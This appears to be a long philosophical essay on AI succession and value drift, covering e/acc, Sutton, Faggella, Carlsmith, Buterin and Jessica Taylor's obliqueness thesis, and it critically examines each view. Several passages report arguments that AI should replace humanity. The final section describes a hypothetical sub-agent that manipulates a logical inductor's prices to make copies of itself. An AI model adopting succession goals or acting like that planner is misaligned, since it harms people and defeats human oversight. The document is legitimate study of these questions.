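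Land would probably reply that the paperclip machine couldn't exist. In "Stupid Monsters", he argues that a very intelligent mind would have to think about itself, and so would examine its values as well as its plans. As evidence, he points out that evolution failed to make humans care only about spreading their genes. Taylor doesn't think this shows that such a machine is impossible, though she agrees that building one reliably would be hard. Yudkowsky uses the same fact about evolution to argue that people will struggle to give machines the right goals.

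The human case doesn't support Land's conclusion very well. Humans stopped pursuing the "goal" of spreading genes, but most of them didn't replace it with a love of intelligence. They care about food, sex, friends, children, God and football. So the example may show that goals are hard to pass on, but it gives little reason to expect them all to end up in the same place. (Other writers restated Land's selection argument in 2025 and 2026.)

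The competition might also stop. Taylor notices a conflict between Land's Darwinism and his theory of government. Land admires institutions that discover their mistakes through small experiments rather than by collapsing. A government that became good enough at this could copy any advantage its rivals discovered, and nobody would gain much by leaving it. It would then be close to a singleton and could limit selection, which is impossible according to Land's Social Darwinism.

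### Losing the contest and losing the argument

Even if minds that want only intelligence replace everyone else, as Land predicts, it wouldn't follow that everyone else had been mistaken. If slave-owners had conquered every society that banned slavery, Sewall's case for equal liberty would have been just as good.

Negarestani's central objection is that Land treats winning as proof of being right. A price, for example, shows what people paid under particular conditions, including any coercion or scarcity, but not that those conditions were fair. Negarestani first set out his own view in "The Labor of the Inhuman" (2014) and restated it in December 2025, in a talk he describes as intentionally polemical.

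Vincent Le, who defends Land, thinks that superior minds will filter out human illusions better than our own reasoning could, and that only time will tell which ideas survive. We can reasonably expect a superior mind to find errors in our beliefs, but it wouldn't find any simply by killing us. Negarestani also points out that people who say "only time will tell" offer it as a reason, even though they claim that reasons no longer matter.

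He doesn't want to keep present values fixed. He thinks being human means being able to revise your commitments when someone shows you a problem with them, and he uses "the inhuman" for the way this ability can carry us beyond our current picture of ourselves. He would extend the same status to any machine that could give reasons and accept correction, so it would be wrong to use that machine as a tool. On his view, people could give up many of today's values without loss, provided they did so for reasons others could examine and challenge.

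Negarestani convincingly answers Land's claim that the winner deserves to win, but he does less to show that Land's prediction is wrong. He wants institutions that let people question powerful systems and repair their mistakes, but such institutions take time and money, and rivals may do without them. We can use his standard to judge whether a change in values was justified, but somebody must still have enough power to enforce it.

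## Effective accelerationism and AI succession, 2022–2026

From 2022, a growing number of technologists claimed to have the kind of reasons Negarestani requires for giving up present values. Some appealed to physics, some compared AI systems to children, and some hoped for forms of experience that humans will never have. Several would accept human extinction.

### The will of the universe

According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, in May 2022. He was the physicist Guillaume Verdon. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They credit Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but their own argument starts from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy.

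The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and use more of that energy, a process he calls *dissipative adaptation*. Verdon and bayeslord conclude from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, which is roughly energy spread too thinly to do any work. Living things do this, and intelligence helps them find more energy to use. Companies and states compete for resources on a larger scale. The founders argue that civilisation should therefore grow, become more intelligent and use ever more energy, which they call following the "will of the universe".

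The physics supports much less than this. The founders cite work by Chris Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In its simplest form, Crooks's result compares a process with the same process running backwards:

probability of the process ÷ probability of its reverse = e^(ΔS/k).

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a process produces 10k of entropy, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. This helps explain why broken eggs don't reassemble. But the formula doesn't compare two different futures, such as a galaxy full of cities and a galaxy of bare rock. When England compares different outcomes, the heat released in reaching them is only one of several factors.

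Thermodynamics doesn't determine how fast things happen, either. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. Producing entropy also doesn't require intelligence, since a fire in a library produces it much faster than the people reading there do.

The founders also use the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much its members differ. "Fitness" here means only success at spreading. The founders conclude that regulation slows progress by making everyone more alike. In the Sabbath example, average growth rises fastest, by 0.0025 percentage points a year, when the two groups are equal in size. It stops rising once nobody keeps the Sabbath, because no differences are left. Selection therefore uses up the variety that the founders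 want to protect. They expect free experiment to supply more, but anything new must survive the same selection.

Their case against central planning is better. Planners rely on simple models, receive distorted information and may be corrupt. These are good reasons to let people experiment, but they apply just as well whether the aim is to protect equal liberty or to use more energy.

Even if the physics were right, we couldn't infer from it what we should want. A reader illustrated this in a comment under the post with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. John Saffin made a similar mistake when he defended slavery by appealing to the order God had set in the world. Our help is unnecessary if the universe guarantees more intelligence, and otherwise we still have to decide whether to help. If resistance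 is futile, we have reason to expect the change, but that doesn't give us a reason to welcome it.

The founders have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks consciousness will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. The founders compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of everything. They also tell readers not to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones will outcompete them. They give no evidence for this, and in 2004 Bostrom had described a plausible way for unconscious intelligences to outcompete conscious ones.

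According to a commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. This is reassuring only if competition favours what is valuable, and the commenter agrees that the dispute is mainly about whether markets do this. Verdon's remark also shows that he values consciousness for reasons that don't come from thermodynamics. If unconscious machines used energy faster than conscious ones, the will of the universe would favour them, and he would have to choose between following it and preserving consciousness.

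### Andreessen's promise to humans

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but he wants a different future, in which cheap energy and AI make people richer and healthier and the human population grows to 50 billion. He takes the idea of a "techno-capital machine" from Land but says that the machine serves humans. In a passage that adapts the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, he claims that we are "masters of technology, not mastered by technology", a line quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025).

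Andreessen's stated aims favour a future with billions of prosperous humans over one that has no humans but uses a thousand times as much energy. Someone who followed the will of the universe would prefer the second future. People who hold either view can support the same policies today because both groups oppose slowing AI down.

Andreessen needs a reason to think the machine will keep serving people. One reason is that companies now usually make money by selling people things they want, and they need workers to do it. That reason would become much weaker if AI systems did most of the work and companies sold mainly to each other. Human mastery would then depend on who owned the AI systems and whether the owners could still control them.

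### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, thinks that replacement is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an argument in four steps:

1. Nobody governs the world from a single, unified point of view.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
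4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

He concludes that AI, or humans whom AI has augmented, will succeed us.

The first step is true today, but governments can agree on a limit without sharing a single point of view, as they did when they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth step is plausible when the gap in intelligence is very large, as it is between humans and chimpanzees, though among humans the cleverest people rarely rule. The conclusion also covers very different futures, from augmented humans who might keep most of their present values to a new kind of machine that might keep none. Sutton says the possibilities include bad ones.

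Sutton still encourages people to be proud. He says that, from the point of view of the universe, there was dust, then stars, then planets with life, and now there will be things that minds have designed. Parents can make intelligent children without understanding intelligence, he argues, but designers will understand what they make and be able to improve it. This understanding seems to be what he most wants to pass on. He told Jacobin for its article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that our intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told the magazine that people like Sutton were playing dice with humanity's future and that their efforts should be a crime.

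Sutton also compares AI systems to children. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes an interview in which he asked whether parents would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Most parents would not want an off button, but they do spend years teaching a child not to hurt people, and they would expect the police to stop an adult child who tried to kill everyone.

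Patel similarly said that the Nazis were human, yet we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He suggested that we, like parents, give AI good values without trying to plan everything it does. Sutton asked whether any values were universal, but agreed that it could make sense to teach general principles. He added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is an important concession because most people would not volunteer to be replaced, so if consent matters, succession could be wrong even if it is inevitable.

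### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, wants AI to take over only if it is a *worthy successor*, a mind so capable and morally valuable that we should want it, rather than humanity, to decide the future. His two main requirements are that it be conscious and that it keep developing new abilities and forms of value.

In September 2025, he held a symposium on the idea in New York, which people from several major AI companies attended. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes him comparing consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and have blissful experiences that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? One AI researcher there didn't mind if humans died out, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would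 live on. That is a much lower standard, since a library on an empty planet would also preserve human writing.

Guests on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, disagree about what makes a successor worthy. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astronomer Martin Rees makes consciousness the condition for humans to give way to a successor. A guest called Weaver wants intelligence to expand the range of possible goals and values. The philosopher David Pearce cares most about replacing suffering with bliss. He thinks "digital mind" is a contradiction in terms, so on his view no digital computer could be worthy, however intelligent. In *AI After Us* (2026), Faggella and the journalist Robert Wright discuss whether sentience matters and which kinds of succession to avoid.

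All these tests come from people alive today. Consciousness, understanding and creativity are present human values, though they are near the top of Hanson's ladder of abstraction. So Faggella and someone who wants humans to remain both want to preserve present values, but they disagree about how much detail to preserve. For example, a society of conscious, inventive machines could meet Faggella's two requirements while some of its members owned others as slaves. Anyone who thinks slavery would make that society unworthy is adding a third requirement, equal liberty.

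The Vox article objects that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to people who claim to speak for the universe, which has no point of view. But it doesn't show that the lives of happy machines would be worthless, because the machines would be valuable to themselves too. The worth of their lives also doesn't show that existing people have a duty to make way for them. We don't usually think a couple must leave their house because a happier family could live there.

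### Descendants and llamas

Hanson requires much less of a successor than Faggella does. He thinks machines will inherit the language, laws and habits of the civilisation that makes them, and that this is enough to make them our descendants. He adds that natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, even strange ones, and that fighting our descendants would be an evolutionary mistake. This argument has the same problem as the appeal to the will of the universe, because people don't have to want whatever evolution rewards.

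His argument from consistency is stronger. We expect our distant biological descendants to have values we would find strange, but few people want to control those descendants or prevent their birth. If strange values do not justify stopping our descendants, it is unclear why they would justify stopping machines.

*Why I am not a successionist* replies that slowly evolving into something better is very different from being replaced. Its author imagines chimpanzees raising llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The author would prefer a slower future for our actual descendants to a machine future with more total welfare, but would try to build a good successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

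Whether a particular AI is more like a child or a llama depends partly on how people make it. A computer copy of someone's brain would start with that person's memories and loves, but a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would share almost nothing with us. It also depends on how the AI treats living people. Grandchildren usually inherit the world after their grandparents have lived their own lives, whereas the llamas prevent the chimpanzees from having any young of their own.

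### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit, an AI researcher, thinks these ideas would spread even if they were false. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to see themselves as heroes. Many others dread becoming obsolete or want to be on the winning side. If they all believe that replacing humanity is the next stage of progress, the builders can feel heroic and nobody needs to grieve.

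The ideas needed for such a story already exist. Disgust at human cruelty makes our disappearance seem less sad, and opposition to racism can turn into opposition to favouring humans. Vox reports that in 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for resisting a takeover by digital minds. Kulveit adds that chatbots may now spread these ideas themselves, because a chatbot persona that convinces people it is conscious can gain their time, money and protection.

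His explanation doesn't show that succession would be bad, and he says he is leaving aside whether these ideas are true. The same method could also explain the views of people who oppose succession. Those who fear losing their jobs or status have a motive to believe that replacement is wrong, so everyone has good reason to distrust conclusions that flatter them.

### Should present values survive?

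Kulveit gives separate arguments in an appendix, and several of them don't depend on humans being the best possible minds. He thinks people could become much wiser, individually and together, so we should improve ourselves before making an irreversible choice. He also thinks nobody alive has the right to choose extinction for all future humans. He accuses defenders of succession of moving from the modest claim that some form of it may one day be desirable to the claim that whatever is likely to happen would be good.

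The case for delaying AI succession depends on the risks of waiting. Suppose a good successor is worth 100 and a bad one is worth 0. If handing over power now has a 60% chance of producing a good successor, its expected value is 60. If studying the question for a century first would raise that chance to 90%, waiting is worth about 90, because a century is tiny compared with the billions of years a civilisation could last. But if there is a 40% chance that war or tyranny ruins the future during that century, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 90 = 54, less than the 60 from acting now. These numbers are invented, but anyone who favours a quick handover has to argue that waiting is very dangerous or that we have little left to learn.

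Some supporters of AI succession attach a condition to it. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, a commenter who appears to have written an essay on the subject says we should hand over power only with guarantees that the AIs are smart, reflective and virtuous. One reader replied that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait for the handover, and then use its access to their code to take control of every institution at once. Another asked why an AI that shares human values would adopt a different morality if it discovered one. The condition makes the proposal much more reasonable, but nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI is virtuous, let alone that it will stay virtuous.

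Saffin could have defended his values merely because they were his, so we need a better reason to preserve ours. People who want to keep equal liberty can argue that it protects people from being used for purposes they reject. That reason applies to machines too if they have experiences and purposes of their own. It rules out killing humans to make room for better minds, and it may also rule out creating better minds as our slaves. But it doesn't settle how much of the future humans should control, which is what worries Carlsmith.

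### When control becomes tyranny

In his 2024 series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith discusses Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent many summers among them in Alaska before one killed him. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems might deserve our gentleness but that being gentle won't make them safe.

Carlsmith is equally worried about people who want to keep AI under control. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful mind with slightly wrong values would leave almost nothing of worth. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't also apply to other people. Two humans could reflect on their values for a very long time and end up with very different ones. If small differences can ruin the future, each of them has a reason to take control of it from the other, and from their own grandchildren.

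If Samuel Sewall had been able to fix the values of everyone born after him, he would have abolished slavery and protected later generations from Saffin's defense of it. But he would also have taken away their freedom to reject his own views, and he would probably have made Puritanism permanent. Carlsmith also discusses C. S. Lewis's warning in *The Abolition of Man* that power over human nature would be the power of some people over others, especially those not yet born.

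Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should give up control. He thinks stopping a machine from killing people is no more tyrannical than stopping a human murderer. But he also thinks we shouldn't act like the paperclip machine in the service of better values, because part of what is wrong with it is that it kills everyone and takes everything. He wants us to respect other beings' boundaries, compromise with them and leave them room to live in ways we dislike.

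These norms work best between people who already have values. They give less guidance about creating a mind, because before training there is nobody to persuade or consult. Developers can't avoid influencing what the AI will want, just as parents can't avoid influencing a child, but they can choose whether to let it question what they taught it. Developers also need some protection in case the AI rejects the lesson about respecting boundaries.

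### Buterin's selective acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up some technologies and be more careful with others. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he agrees with Andreessen that technology has done an enormous amount of good, but he thinks markets alone won't choose the best direction for it. He calls his alternative *d/acc*, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

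He favours technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over everyone else. Vaccines and better ventilation make pandemics less dangerous, secure software makes hacking harder, and tools for checking claims make it harder to deceive people. If defence is easy, people with different values can live side by side without needing to control one another to feel safe.

Buterin thinks AI is different from earlier inventions because it could replace humans as the most capable minds on Earth. He worries even about friendly AI. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, kind and brilliant machines run a society in which humans live very well, but Buterin thinks those humans are little more than pets. He would rather connect human brains to computers so that people remain part of the thinking. He is willing to change human biology a great deal to preserve people's ability to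 make important decisions.

Competition may put companies that follow Buterin's plan to keep humans involved in decisions at a disadvantage. A company that waits for a person to approve each decision will be slower than one that doesn't, just as the Sabbath-keepers were slower than people who worked every day. Unless human judgment turns out to be good enough to make up for the delay, the plan needs agreements that stop the fastest competitors from removing humans. A brain implant that gives someone more influence over a machine could also let the machine's owner influence that person.

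In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested making people legally liable for harm that their AI systems cause. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from several international bodies. Each signature would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's machines while leaving another's running. The scheme would work only if the countries that make and buy the chips agreed to it before they needed it.

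## Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis: why beliefs and values may not separate, 2024

Buterin's plan to connect human brains to computers would keep people involved in important decisions, but it wouldn't preserve their present values if becoming more intelligent changes what a mind wants. Jessica Taylor thinks it does, though unlike Land, she doesn't expect every mind to end up wanting the same thing. Her 2024 essay on the obliqueness thesis grew out of her review of Land's blog posts, but it is mostly an argument against orthogonality.

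### Two denials and a claim

Taylor denies both diagonality and strong orthogonality. She thinks that agents don't tend to divide neatly into beliefs, which become more accurate until every very intelligent mind agrees, and values, which stay the same however much the agent learns. In her view, some of the beliefs and values that guide a mind change as it thinks, without ending up the same in every mind.

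Taylor says little against diagonality because she expects few readers to believe it. Her main objection is that theories of ideal rationality leave open both an agent's utilities and its starting probabilities for claims it can't test. For example, two perfect reasoners could disagree forever about what lies beyond the observable universe.

She interprets strong orthogonality as a claim about the length of computer programs:

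length of agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant.

Suppose a certain level of intelligence takes a million bits, and each of two goals takes 1,000 bits to write down. If strong orthogonality is true, the two agents' programs are about equally long. But one goal might use concepts that the mind needs anyway, and so add only 990 bits. Researchers often assume that each extra bit makes a program half as likely. On that assumption, the agent with the shorter program would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the other. Strong orthogonality would then be false, but weak orthogonality could still be true, because both agents are possible. AI developers don't pick programs at random, so this ratio doesn't apply to their products.

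Taylor offers several informal arguments for her thesis rather than a proof, because she thinks nobody has a mathematically rigorous case for or against orthogonality. Some are about changes in ontology, symmetries between the things people value, and the untidiness of the human brain. The other four are about whether beliefs and values can be separated.

### Minds with limited computing power

Maximising expected utility takes far too much calculation in a complicated world. If an action's result depends on 60 yes-or-no facts, there are 2⁶⁰ (more than a billion billion) combinations to consider. Real minds take shortcuts, such as sampling a few possibilities or repeating what worked last time.

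Taylor concludes that we can't assume a mind of modest intelligence has a utility function. Its preferences may be circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller, who keeps paying to travel between Memphis, New York and Chicago. A more intelligent traveller would notice the wasted fares and change one of these preferences. If more intelligent agents tend to have more consistent values, strong orthogonality is false. Taylor also doubts weak orthogonality, because inconsistent values may limit how intelligent an agent can become.

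The traveller's case shows how values could change without converging. To be consistent, the traveller must change a preference, but reversing any one of the three would break the circle. Depending on which one is reversed, the traveller's favourite city could be Memphis, New York or Chicago.

But this argument gives an agent no reason to change values that are already consistent, such as the single goal of making paperclips. One reader of Taylor's essay therefore thought that weak orthogonality survives, because an agent of any intelligence should be able to arrive at any consistent goal that refers to real things. Human values are often inconsistent, so the argument is a bigger problem for them than for Yudkowsky's paperclip machine.

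Another reader asked why the goals of limited agents must be manageable, since people often want things they can't achieve. Taylor replied that she meant goals a mind is too simple to have. An animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as a mathematician does. This is true, but Bostrom had already made an exception for minds too simple to contain a complicated goal. Taylor's point also doesn't show that a goal will change once a mind is able to have it.

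### Does intelligence make agents consistent?

Taylor's argument assumes that agents who don't maximise expected utility will lose out, and so have a reason to change. Many writers on AI safety have said that "coherence theorems" prove this. Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem proves such agents are liable to choose a plan worse than another they could have chosen. The most famous theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't show that anything bad happens to an agent who violates an axiom.

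One of the axioms is *completeness*, which requires an agent to be able to compare any two options. Suppose a student can't decide between a job at a law firm and a place in an orchestra. If she were indifferent, a $100 bonus from the law firm would make her choose it, but she still can't decide. A trickster could get her to trade the law job with the bonus for the orchestra place, and then trade the orchestra place for the law job without the bonus. She might accept both trades and end up $100 worse off. But she could avoid this, even with incomplete preferences, by refusing any job she likes less than one she gave up.

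One critic said that, by Thornley's reasoning, there are no impossibility theorems about voting either, because the assumptions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley replied that he had used the same definition of "coherence theorem" as earlier writers, and that no theorem fits it. He thinks the important question is whether advanced machines will satisfy the four axioms, which depends partly on how people build them.

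Taylor's argument needs only a tendency towards consistency, and Grace (2021) had already defended a similar claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. But the student has learned to avoid losses without learning to compare the two careers. Growing intelligence might similarly remove only the inconsistencies that harm an agent. In that case, values would change less than Taylor expects.

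### Exchanging beliefs for values

She next argues that we can exchange an agent's beliefs for values without changing what the agent does, an argument she credits to the researcher Abram Demski.

Suppose Adam's friend can either pay for his lawsuit or try to buy Adam's freedom from Saffin. The friend thinks the judge is equally likely to be honest or corrupt. The lawsuit is worth 4 if the judge is honest and 0 if the judge is corrupt, so its expected value is 2. Trying to buy Adam's freedom is worth 1 if the judge is honest and 2 if the judge is corrupt, so its expected value is 1.5. The friend therefore pays for the lawsuit.

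A second friend gives the honest judge twice as much weight as the first friend does, but cares half as much about what happens if the judge is honest. The first friend's two weights were equal, so the second friend's probabilities are 2/3 that the judge is honest and 1/3 that the judge is not.

| | Honest judge | Corrupt judge | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First friend: probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
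| Sue | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Buy | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Second friend: probability | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Sue | 2 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Buy | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

The second friend sues too. Both expected values are two-thirds of what they were, so their order is the same. This works for any set of actions and any number of possible worlds. If we multiply a world's probability by some positive number and divide every utility in that world by the same number, the two changes cancel out. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 then changes every expected value by the same factor, so someone who saw only the choices could never tell the two friends apart.

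Taylor's formula has a small gap, because it defines utility as a function of the outcome but divides by a number that depends on the world. Suppose a third option leads to the same outcome, worth 2 to the first friend, whether the judge is honest or corrupt. The second friend must value that outcome at 1 if the judge is honest and 2 if he is corrupt. A function of outcomes can't give one outcome two values, so each outcome must include which world it happened in. This closes the gap but makes the second friend rather strange, since he cares half as much about Adam's freedom just because the judge is honest. We might reasonably prefer the first description, though the choices don't prove it right.

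Taylor adds that we could even describe all agents as having the same goal and different beliefs about what achieves it. Sewall and Saffin might have described themselves this way. Both wanted to do God's will, but they disagreed about whether God willed slavery. It isn't obvious whether they disagreed about facts or about values.

She then argues that beliefs clearly depend on intelligence, and that if beliefs and values are interchangeable, values probably depend on it too. She considers this weaker than her first argument. An opponent could say that values and certain starting assumptions stay fixed while other beliefs improve. She doubts that anyone can separate those assumptions from the other beliefs.

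A bigger problem is that ambiguity about an agent's values doesn't show that they change. Suppose both friends hear a rumour that is twice as likely if the judge is corrupt. By Bayes' rule, the first friend's probability that the judge is honest falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the second friend's falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Suing is now worth 4/3 to the first friend and buying 5/3, while suing is worth 1 to the second and buying 5/4. Both switch to buying without any change in their utilities, and we still can't tell them apart. For ideal reasoners, then, the exchange gives no reason to expect values to change. It helps Taylor only if real minds can't learn by changing their probabilities alone, and she needs her other arguments to show that.

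### The paperclip payment again

Taylor uses the same idea to answer Yudkowsky's argument about the aliens who pay for paperclips. She accepts most of it, but points out that it would feel awkward to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, so Yudkowsky has his readers imagine an unusual belief that leads to the same behaviour. She thinks anyone who finds his example convincing has already accepted that beliefs can substitute for values.

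Taylor suggests changing the story so that the aliens pay in the distant future, perhaps in another universe. The people making paperclips would then never see whether the payment arrived, which makes their belief more like a final value. As they became more intelligent, they would change their minds about which aliens were honest, which were able to pay, and what each would reward. Their conclusions would depend partly on what they had assumed at the start. So different groups might never agree, and each group's plans would change as it learned more.

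That is probably what would happen to people working for pay, but a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake has no opinion about aliens to revise. To describe it as a believer, we would have to say that it remains certain of payment whatever it learns. This would be a foolish belief for a person to hold, but it isn't obviously foolish to go on wanting something whatever you learn. So Taylor's answer weakens the comparison between the people and the machine without showing that the machine's goal would change. (She also thinks it would have to decide what counts as a paperclip as its ontology changed.)

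### A market in mathematical statements

The people in Taylor's story hold a belief they can never test. She uses a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which she helped develop, to work out what happens to such beliefs as a mind thinks for longer.

Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows logically from any other truth, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as certain about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2, while real reasoners have to calculate it first.

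*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner as a market. For each mathematical statement, traders can buy and sell a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement, so a price of 50 cents means 50%. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven statements. The traders are computer programs, including every program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

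The market is a *logical inductor* if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, about one in ten digits of π is a 7. Suppose that every day the market charges 20 cents for a share that pays $1 if some new, distant digit is a 7. A trader who sells one share a day will make an average profit of 10 cents a share, because only about one share in ten pays out. In a logical inductor, the price must therefore move towards 10 cents, long before anyone has calculated the digits.

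Some statements never pay out. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a computer can list, leaves some statements *undecidable*, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that the price of an undecidable statement still settles eventually. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60, making 20 cents each time without waiting for a proof.

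However, the price can't settle at zero. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on shares when the price falls below 50 cents, another 25 cents when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. Each purchase would buy at least one share. If the price kept falling towards zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for less than $1, and no proof would ever rule out that each share is worth $1. For a similar reason, the price can't settle at $1.

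For example, some computer programs will run forever, although the axioms can't prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor learns to give a low probability to such programs stopping within any particular time that a computer can calculate. But the probability it gives to their stopping eventually never falls to zero.

### Neither fixed nor the same for everyone

Every price in a single market, then, converges. Diagonality would require all markets to converge on the same prices, and Taylor says they needn't. One market might settle at 30% for an undecidable statement and another at 70%, and the theorem prover would never show either to be wrong. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* describes two different logical inductors that use the same axioms of arithmetic. Its example doesn't prove Taylor's point, because it uses statements that a computer can eventually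 check, so both markets end up with the right answers.

The prices of undecidable statements don't stay fixed either. Suppose such a statement costs 70 cents and its negation costs 50. Exactly one of them is true, so a trader can sell one share of each, collect $1.20 and owe only $1. Such trades push the prices towards a total of $1, perhaps to 60 and 40 cents. Nobody can tell in advance which statements are undecidable, so a designer can't shield their prices from trading.

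Taylor suggests extending the market to values by adding symbols for utility to its language. The market might then price the statement that every copy of a person has an equal right to liberty and the rival statement that only the original has that right. If their prices were 70 and 50 cents, traders would push them down too. Over time, the market's judgments about value would change as they became more consistent with each other. But two markets could still end up disagreeing about copies.

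If minds work like this, present values may be especially at risk because they come early. Prices in a mature market hardly change, because traders could reliably profit from a price that kept moving up and down. A mind's values might likewise settle eventually, as Omohundro's argument predicts, but only after much thinking had changed the ones it started with.

The theory is a limited guide to real minds because its results describe what happens in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could set every price to zero on the 23rd day and the market would still qualify as a logical inductor. The same is true of any finite number of days. So we can't use the theory to predict how much a mind's values would change in a century or even a million years. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their method wastes computing power and doesn't make decisions.

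A designer could also keep utilities out of the market by writing the machine's goal as fixed code and using the market only for its beliefs. Taylor replies that some of those beliefs would still matter as much as goals do. Suppose two machines have the same fixed goal, to protect conscious beings, but one comes to believe that copies of people are conscious and the other doesn't. If no test can settle the question, one machine will protect the copies and the other may delete them. This is a good reason to doubt that writing down the right goal is enough. But it is natural to say that the machines have the same values and different beliefs. Taylor has to rely on her argument that beliefs and values are interchangeable to call this a difference in values.

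One reader objected that strong orthogonality already allows for this. The thesis is only that there is no *extra* difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal, and a goal that depends on an undecidable statement is hard for any agent to pursue. This is a fair reply if we are asking how well a machine can protect conscious beings, but it is less convincing if the machine's idea of what it should protect changes as it thinks, because then the goal itself seems to have changed.

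One could also defend orthogonality by finding something in the market that never changes. If a machine started with a probability for every mathematical statement and changed these only by applying Bayes' rule to new theorems, its starting probabilities could serve as unchanging values. Taylor says researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried for some time to interpret logical induction this way, without success.

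They partly succeeded. *Universal Inductors* describes a version that treats new theorems as evidence and whose probabilities are consistent with each other at every stage, rather than only in the long run. According to *What are universal inductors again*, a program matches strings of ones and zeros to mathematical sentences, assumes that the strings for proven theorems are correct, and reads off the probabilities of the others. But the underlying probabilities still change from stage to stage as the computer does more work, so they don't provide the fixed part that a defender of orthogonality wants. *Universal Inductors* also left open whether any two such inductors must end up with probabilities within a constant factor of each other. If so, that would limit how far two ideal reasoners could disagree.

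### When a part takes over

Taylor's fourth argument is about machines designed to keep beliefs and values apart. She thinks these designs tend to fail because part of the machine develops its own goals and takes control. Researchers call such a part an *optimization daemon*.

Suppose a company builds a machine that consults a logical inductor, which is a market where a huge number of programs bet on claims. The machine takes whichever action market prices predict will produce the most paperclips. One of the programs is a capable planner that wants something else, such as more copies of itself. For years it trades honestly and grows rich, which gives it more influence over prices. It then bids up the claim that a certain new factory would produce a record number of paperclips. The machine builds the factory, which makes copies of the planner instead. The planner loses its bet, but it no longer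 needs the money because it has the copies it wanted.

The company had specified paperclips as the value and left beliefs to the market. This separation failed because something in the part that handled beliefs had values of its own. Taylor concludes from several imagined failures like this that any workable way to separate beliefs from values will be hard to find and very different from the obvious one.

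The reader who defended weak orthogonality was confident that people could design a kind of immune system against such takeovers. A self-improving intelligent agent would also know about the danger and avoid designs that gave control to a part with very different goals. This is plausible for an agent that already understands itself well, but the first machines to face the problem may not understand themselves that well.

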